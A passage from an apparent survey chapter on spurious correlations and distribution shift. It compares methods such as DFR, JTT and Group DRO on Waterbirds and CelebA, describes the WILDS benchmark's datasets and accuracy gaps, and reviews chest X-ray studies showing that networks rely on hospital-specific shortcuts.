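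These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which could explain why they recognized birds so well. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without this pretraining. They used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit as the spurious feature. When the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, logistic regression on the network's features recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the spurious digit always agreed with the label, the method still worked if the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from using a core feature in its predictions even when the network still represents that feature, though in extreme cases the representation is worse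 too.

Retraining the last layer also has limits on larger tasks. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to images with altered textures, the share of shape-based decisions on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on images with altered textures gives 81.4%.

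Later papers trace some of these limits to the network's structure. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and reports higher worst-group accuracy from selecting features from all layers. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) instead attributes the problem to a common step just before the last layer, which averages each feature over all positions in the image and so mixes the object with its surroundings.

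Chew and Wang measured this mixing by replacing either the core or the spurious part of a stacked image and recording how much the prediction changed. The core part accounted for 70% of the total change with ERM, 82% after DFR, and 95% when they replaced the averaging with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position. The figure was 96% for a network trained without the spurious correlation. The module still needs the same kind of balanced training set as DFR.

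### Inferring the groups from mistakes

If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early mistakes reveal the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this to do without group labels in the training set. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, about 40 to 60 on Waterbirds.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
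3. Train a new network on the same data with each listed example repeated several times.

The list for Waterbirds has about 257 images, judging from the percentages that Liu and colleagues report. It includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 69 landbirds on water. More than half of the list, about 136 images, consists of waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassifies these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Dropping them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the class imbalance. The choice of individual images within each group hardly matters, since swapping each image for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

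*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks at the same time. One is deliberately biased towards easy examples. If p is the probability that it gives to the correct label, it minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

(1 − p^k) / k

for a constant k between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^k. With k = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The biased network thus concentrates on examples that it already gets right and neglects the exceptions, which is the opposite of what the logistic loss does.

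The other network trains on the ordinary loss but weights each example by

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 5% and the debiased one gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 99% and 90%, it is only 0.09. When Liu and colleagues tested this method, it scored 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT.

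*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses an ERM network's mistakes to change the learned features instead of reweighting the examples. It treats the ERM network's prediction as a guess at the spurious feature. A second network then learns similar features for images with the same label but different ERM predictions, and dissimilar features for images with different labels but the same ERM prediction. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.8%, about the same as Group DRO.

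All of these methods need a network that has not yet memorized the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for a signal that remains after memorization. Kumar reasons that the prediction for a memorized image depends on details peculiar to that image, so a small disturbance should change the prediction more easily. The procedure blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network with the resulting four groups balanced.

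On Waterbirds, blurring flagged about 70% of the images in the two small groups, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The last two groups are so large that only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from the small groups. Retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% without any group labels, about four fifths of the gain Kumar got by balancing the true groups, which reached 85.8%. The evidence is a single run on one dataset, with one blur strength and no comparison with JTT under the same conditions.

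### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table lists worst-group accuracies by year of result. Those from 2019 to 2022 are historical. The scores for ERM, JTT and Learning from Failure come from Liu and colleagues, and the Waterbirds score for Correct-N-Contrast comes from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Year | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
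| ERM | 2021 | Tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Reweighting groups | 2021 | Training and tuning | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling groups | 2021 | Training and tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| DFR | 2022 | Last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 2021 | Tuning | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 2021 | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 2022 | Tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% |
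| Blurring and balancing | 2026 | None | 80.8% | – |
| Generated backgrounds with Group DRO | 2026 | Training and tuning | 92.5% | – |

The last row is the method of Yadav and colleagues. They cut out each bird, use an image generator to add four new backgrounds around it, train a network to give the same bird similar features on all of them, and then apply Group DRO. In their comparison, DFR scored 92.3% on Waterbirds and plain Group DRO 91.6%, which left almost no room for improvement. The gain was larger on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images with different surroundings, where the method reached 81.7%, DFR 72.8% and Group DRO 67.1%.

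*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) also relies on labels for the spurious feature. The method trains a second network to predict the background and penalizes the main network for relying on the same image regions as the second. The best variant's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.5%, compared with 86.0% for Group DRO in the same set-up. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because Medina et al. had used Waterbirds results to choose which variants to evaluate. On the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 54.9% for ERM, but with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs.

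### Group labels hidden in the tuning

JTT and Learning from Failure train the network without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the settings, including when to stop training. They picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. When they picked those with the highest average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
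|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions. A developer who does not know the spurious feature cannot compute worst-group accuracy, and so cannot expect the higher scores in the table.

A remedy can also look better than it is if ERM is tuned less carefully. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and selected by worst-group accuracy, ERM alone reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. JTT scored 85.6% and 75.6% in the same trial, so its large advantage over ERM disappeared. Liu and colleagues had also tuned ERM for the worst group, which suggests that the range of settings matters as well as the selection criterion. Sampling the two classes equally often, without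 group labels in training, gave 86.1% and 82.9%.

Every method in that trial lost between 10 and 24 points on average over the four datasets when the validation set had no group labels. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that anyone who has such labels also use them to train the last layer.

The number of labels can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues reduced the validation set to 119 images, but only 76.0% when they halved that number. The developer still needs to know the spurious feature and have enough examples that break the correlation.

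The validation data usually contain the same correlation as the training data, so examples that break it are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated this situation using small image datasets with very strong correlations in both the training and validation sets. They found that having so few minority examples in the validation set made the choice of model and settings unreliable. Sampling error explains this. If a model is right on 80% of a group, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points with ten examples and 1.6 points with 600. A developer who uses ten examples to pick the best of 50 models is therefore likely to choose one that scored well by chance.

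Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. Those three generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It edits images to find which changes flip the network's prediction, then adds edited images to the training data to break the correlation. The comparison calls for caution because Bender is also an author of the paper that introduced this method, and because the study applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased instead of using it from the start of training.

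All the methods in the study except counterfactual knowledge distillation need group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried labels from an automated tool. It clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, the cases where a developer would most need it.

### Results across many datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their main results use no group labels in training or tuning, so they ran methods designed for groups, such as Group DRO, with each class as a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays.

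| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 66.2% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced classes (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Resampling classes | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
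| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 52.9% |

JTT had reached 81.1% on CelebA when tuned by group, but in this comparison it fell below ERM on that dataset. Averaged over all datasets, JTT was no better than ERM, and Learning from Failure was clearly worse. The methods that retrain only the last layer did best, which supports the view that ERM often learns adequate features.

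That view does not hold for every kind of shift. Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their dominant problem and measured how much balancing the last layer improved on ERM. The gain was 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for rare classes. It was zero where certain attributes were rare regardless of class, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes that were absent from training. This last case resembles diversity shift, and no form of balancing helped. Yang and colleagues infer that rare attributes require better features, but balancing the data for feature learning added only 1.1 points for them.

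They also propose tuning without group labels by selecting the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Across six datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below the best available, compared with 15.0 points below when selecting by overall accuracy. The rule works well when the worst group belongs to a class on which the model does badly overall, as with blond men in CelebA. It would fail in the scanner example from the first section, where following the mark is more accurate than following the shadow in both classes, so the rule would choose a model that follows the mark.

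Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete goal. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label. A more robust model for a rare disease may therefore detect it in more patients from a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

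The best method varies by dataset. In the table above, DFR leads on Waterbirds by a wide margin but does worse than ERM on MultiNLI. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) also found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. They set out three conditions that a benchmark should satisfy and concluded that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well remedies perform. They also judged several remedies too unreliable for widespread use. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, rather than by its average rank. To judge that similarity, a developer needs some idea of what the spurious feature is and how strongly it correlates with the label.

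## The WILDS benchmark and the size of the accuracy drops

Experiments with planted correlations show which features a model relies on, but not how much accuracy it loses when the data change naturally. Koh and colleagues built WILDS to measure that loss. Its ten datasets contain shifts that developers face in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year. The main results date from 2021 and come from networks that are small by current standards.

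Models that are robust to artificial changes in their data are not necessarily robust to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models withstood image corruptions such as noise but not a change of dataset. They also cite a training method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

### How the datasets were chosen

With specialists from each field, Koh and colleagues looked for datasets that met three criteria:

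- a standard model must do substantially worse because of the shift;
- the split between training and test data, and the score, must reflect a real use;
- the training data must come from several domains and record the domain of each example.

The second criterion excludes, for example, a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on night-time ones, because any sensible developer would collect both. The third ensures that the training data contain information a remedy can use. If all the training slides came from one hospital, no method could tell from them which features vary between hospitals.

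Five of the datasets test domain generalization and one tests subpopulation shift. The other four are hybrids, in which a model must handle new domains and also do well on every subpopulation. In one hybrid, a model estimates wealth in countries absent from training, and its score is the lower of its results for urban and rural areas.

### Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 such slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

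Earlier work on similar slides suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from staining. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that the scanners also differ, with three of the hospitals using the same type and the other two each using a different one. Li and colleagues name traces of staining and sample collection as possible spurious features.

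However, each hospital contributes equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so the hospital itself cannot predict the label, unlike in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues. Stain could still correlate with the label within a hospital, because some slides contain more tumour than others and may differ in colour. Alternatively, the network may not rely on a spurious correlation and may fail because it has never seen the new colours.

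### iWildCam: animals at a new camera

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras in several countries. The model chooses among 182 classes, nearly all of them species, and about 35% of the photographs show no animal. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to the splits at random, with 243 for training and 48 others for testing.

Lighting, viewing angle, vegetation, background and the mix of species all change from one camera to the next. The background is the likely spurious feature, since a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with the species that visit it.

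The main score is macro F1. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of that class's photographs that the model identifies correctly. Macro F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all classes, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as the ocellated turkey, which appears in 8% of all photographs. This suits conservation work, where rare species often matter most.

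### CivilComments: mentions of identity

CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers read each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. They also recorded whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

The mention of an identity may be a spurious feature. If many of the training comments that mention a group are toxic, a classifier may also flag harmless comments about that group. The training and test comments come from different articles but otherwise have the same distribution. The shift comes from measuring accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label, instead of averaging over all comments. These groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

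Koh and colleagues measure accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments about each identity because a single accuracy per identity could hide a bias. A classifier might be equally accurate for two identities even though it wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other.

### FMoW: later years and different regions

FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Both sets cover Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and the score is the accuracy in the region where it is lowest.

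Construction changes how places look over time, and regions differ in landscape and architecture. A network might learn to recognize schools partly by surroundings typical of the regions and years in its training data, but no single spurious feature is as obvious as the background in wildlife camera photos. The regions are also coarse. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same images by country instead, because the images vary so much within each continent.

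### The other six datasets

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What changes | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received | Batch of experiments | Domain generalization |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule | Structural family of the molecule | Domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | Positions of wheat heads in a photograph of a field | Country and recording session | Domain generalization |
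| PovertyMap | Household wealth in the area of a satellite image | Country, urban or rural area | Hybrid |
| Amazon | Star rating that goes with a product review | Reviewer | Hybrid |
| Py150 | Next piece of a Python program | Code repository | Hybrid |

The RxRx1 experiments repeat one design in 51 batches. Despite careful control of conditions such as temperature, the batches look different. These differences can be hard to remove because their causes may affect the same biology as the treatments. For example, a richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and a change in a gene that controls growth can do the same.

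### What to compare the shifted accuracy with

A model's accuracy on shifted data is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, but one dataset may be harder than the other. For example, models in GlobalWheat are trained on European fields and tested on fields in North America and Australia. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart when they grow densely, so a model might do worse in regions with denser wheat even if it had been trained on data from those regions.

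Let A(P, Q) be the accuracy of a model that trains on distribution P and is tested on Q. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

A(train, train) − A(train, test) = [A(train, train) − A(test, test)] + [A(test, test) − A(train, test)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty. The second is the effect of the shift, the loss from training on the wrong distribution. Isolating that effect requires evaluating on the test distribution throughout and changing only the training data. Koh and colleagues describe three main ways to obtain the in-distribution figure.

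- Test-to-test trains one model on data from the test distribution and compares it with the ordinary model on the same test data. This controls for difficulty and measures the second bracket directly. It needs as many labelled examples from the test domains as the ordinary training set has, which none of the ten datasets could supply.
- Mixed-to-test replaces part of the training data with data from the test domains and evaluates on the remaining test data. This also controls for difficulty. It can understate the gap, because the model has to fit both distributions at once. A good result confirms that a single model can do so.
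- Train-to-train evaluates the ordinary model on held-out data from its training distribution. It holds the model fixed but does not control for difficulty. The comparison is reasonable for iWildCam, where chance decided which cameras went into the test set.

Four datasets have results for both mixed-to-test and train-to-train.

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 points | 11.9 points |
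| GlobalWheat | 25.9 points | 13.7 points |
| FMoW | 26.0 points | 16.3 points |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 points | 9.9 points |

For GlobalWheat, the usual gap shrinks by nearly half when accuracy is compared only on the test fields, because some recording sessions are hard even for models trained on data from them. In one session from Arizona, where leaves hid many wheat heads and the photographs had strong contrast, accuracy was 48.9% with data from that session in the training set and 17.9% without it. In a session from Saskatchewan, the figures were 78.3% and 77.1%, so the change of continent barely reduced accuracy there.

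The smaller gap for Camelyon17 is probably an underestimate. Koh and colleagues added only one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training data, to keep enough for testing. Adding that slide raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, and more slides might have raised it further.

The usual comparison can also understate the effect of a shift, as it does in RxRx1. The held-out images from its training batches contain slightly more of a rare cell type on which the model does badly, which lowers in-distribution accuracy and shrinks the measured gap.

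For the remaining datasets, Koh and colleagues chose comparisons that the data allowed. They compared average performance with performance on the worst group for CivilComments, and with performance on reviewers the model served poorly for Amazon. For OGB-MolPCBA, they compared performance on the official split with performance on a random one. None of these comparisons controls for differences in difficulty between the examples being compared.

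### Results of ordinary training

The table gives the 2021 results for ERM. Higher scores are always better, but the metric varies between datasets, so the datasets can't be ranked by severity from the size of their gaps.

| Dataset | Score | Comparison | In distribution | Out of distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
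| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation with true wealth, lower of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
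| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The Camelyon17 result depends heavily on details of the experiment. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and accuracy at the validation hospital did not predict which runs would do well. Accuracy also depends on which hospital is used for evaluation. It averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital, though this figure is somewhat inflated because training stopped at the point where accuracy there was highest. When Koh and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on the training hospitals, in-distribution accuracy rose to 98.7% and accuracy at the test hospital fell to 65.8%, a gap of 32.9 points.

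For iWildCam, the size of the drop depends on which score is used. Macro F1 fell by 16.0 points, but accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Most photographs are empty or show common animals, so a network can do much worse on rare species with little effect on its accuracy. The two scores can even move in opposite directions. The validation cameras had a higher macro F1 (37.4) than the test cameras but a lower accuracy (62.7%), partly because they took fewer empty photographs and recorded different species. Accuracy at the worst camera would be even less reliable. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) points out that some cameras have only a handful of photographs, so a single error can decide the score.

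The CivilComments gap is the largest in the table, but it is weak evidence that the classifier treats identity terms as signs of toxicity. Such a classifier would wrongly flag harmless comments, whereas the ERM model more often missed toxic ones. It recognized only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. Toxic comments are the rarer class, and sampling both classes equally in training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Class imbalance therefore seems to account for a good part of the gap. Noisy labels may account for some of the rest, if crowdworkers disagree more often about comments on certain groups. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training on one group at a time, because the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

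### When two shifts combine

The regional differences in FMoW appear only when the year changes as well. On held-out images from the training years, accuracy was about 58% even in the worst region. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a presentation of the benchmark, David, Kundaje and colleagues report that accuracy on images from 2016 onwards was 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. Testing each region on images from the training years would not have revealed the low accuracy in Africa.

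A shortage of African training images cannot fully explain the drop. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares many models on FMoW and other shifts, notes that Africa is generally the worst region although Oceania has fewer training images. Part of the drop may come from label shift, if the mix of buildings and land uses in the African images changed between the two periods. Adding later images to the training set raised worst-region accuracy to 48.6%, still about ten points below the figure for the training years, so the later images seem to be harder in themselves.

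PovertyMap shows the same effect in a milder form, as the performance gap between urban and rural areas is wider in countries that were absent from training. Amazon does not show it, since performance varies about as much among familiar reviewers as among new ones. Whether two shifts compound each other therefore depends on the data and cannot be determined by testing each shift separately.

### Shifts that caused little or no drop

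Koh and colleagues also examined several datasets that they left out of the benchmark, including BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The task was to list the kinds of object in each image, and changes of driver, weather, time of day and location caused no substantial drop in accuracy. David and colleagues say that this holds for the change between day and night if the training set is diverse enough. Other researchers found drops on the same images when models had to locate or outline the objects, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the drops are larger on harder tasks.

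Customer reviews gave similar results. WILDS includes the shift to new Amazon reviewers, but Koh and colleagues also tested Amazon reviews for shifts between product categories and over time, and Yelp reviews for shifts between users and over time. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops in accuracy.

In another dataset, models performed much worse on some racial groups and locations than on others, but distribution shift was not the cause. The data record stops by the New York City police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, and the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy and any model that would support it, used the data to study how such disparities arise. Training specifically on the groups with poor predictions did not help, as it should have if the cause had been too little training data from them.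 Predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

A dataset could also fail by being too difficult. In one genomics task, a model predicts where certain proteins bind to DNA in new cell types. The proteins form different complexes in different cells, so the same stretch of DNA can be labeled "bound" in one cell type and "unbound" in another. Performance did drop, but no model could fit all the cell types even when trained on all of them, and some splits were much harder than others. Many medical datasets pose a related problem, because the relation between input and label can change abruptly when a hospital changes a procedure or the definition of a diagnosis, and older data may contain nothing to prepare a model for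 the change.

The benchmark shows that large drops occur in fields as different as pathology and programming, but not how common they are, because it includes only datasets with a large drop. The excluded datasets show that a new location or a later year can also be harmless, as the change of region was for the intensive-care records in the study by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues. The benchmark also leaves out some severe changes in the relation between input and label that no method could be expected to learn.

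### Tracing a drop to its cause

Even a drop that is clearly due to a shift may have nothing to do with a spurious correlation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in loss into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels for the same inputs. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's expected loss at input x under each. The method compares the two on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

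s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], which is large if harder but familiar inputs become more frequent;
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], which is large if the same inputs now go with different labels;
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], which is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Cai and colleagues estimate these terms by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. They count an input as shared if the classifier cannot confidently assign it to either set.

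They first tried the method on an accuracy drop whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, but withheld people's level of education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to the second term, and a model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

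For FMoW, Cai and colleagues applied the method to the internal features of an ERM network instead of the raw images. Most of the drop came from the first and third terms, so the main problem was a change in which features occur rather than in what they indicate. The breakdown was different for a second network, which they trained to make its features look alike in old and new images. Less of its drop came from changes in which features occur and more from changes in what the features indicate, and its accuracy on the new images was no better.

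However, a spurious correlation can cause an accuracy drop even when the second term is small. In the scanner example, the mark agrees with the label for 95% of patients in training and 20% at the new hospital, so the error rate of a classifier that follows the mark rises from 5% to 80%. If the inputs are the mark and the shadow, the second term accounts for 61 of these 75 points and the other two terms for 14. If the shadow always matched the label but the classifier still followed the mark, the error rate would rise by the same 75 points. The second term would be zero, however, because each combination of shadow and mark would have the same label at both hospitals. The method would then attribute the whole drop to changed inputs, even though the classifier's reliance on the mark would cause every error.

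## Field evidence from hospitals

Accuracy can drop at a new hospital for many reasons. To show that a model relies on traces of the hospital in the images, researchers have to change those traces, or their link to the disease, and check whether the predictions change too. Three X-ray studies published between 2018 and 2020 did this in different ways. The networks they tested are old, but newer models for tissue slides have a similar weakness.

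### Pneumonia: changing the link between hospital and disease

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 on new X-rays from the NIH and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. A model trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on those from the NIH. Neither model did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays than on new ones from the hospital where it was trained.

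The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two together, but 0.815 in Indiana. That drop overstates what the network lost by moving, because a model can score well on the combined test set just by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, already gives an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital that rule is useless, because it gives every patient the same score. The network's own AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than in either of them.

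A separate network, trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens made this easy, but they weren't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. These results show that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network uses it.

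To test whether a model uses the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and men and women had equal rates. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column of the table can be calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate alone.

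| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC from knowing only the hospital | AUC of the network on both sources | AUC of the network in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on X-rays from the same two sources, so it must have used the hospital to make its predictions. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the data there contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest AUCs overlap.

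Training at a single hospital does not remove spurious correlations. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

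### COVID-19: editing the image

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this practice with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. In such a collection, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. Networks trained on these images did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

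The positive and negative cases in the Spanish collection came from the same region, but networks trained on it also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other collection. The negative X-rays came from one hospital, and the positive ones came from several hospitals over a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues then ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the meaning of the label could have changed, since images in publications tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

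Heat maps of the networks' decisions often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, as well as the edges of the image. To check whether these regions mattered, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but not how much each contributed to overall accuracy.

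Even good performance at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. Positive and negative patients are also positioned differently in the Spanish data, so some of the accuracy that remained after the move may have come from a shortcut too.

Shortcuts depend partly on how the images were collected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether detectors for particular image properties can separate positive from negative cases. Detectors for sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive Spanish images used by DeGrave and colleagues, so a dataset can pass this test and still introduce a shortcut when a developer combines it with another.

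### Hip fractures: matching the patients

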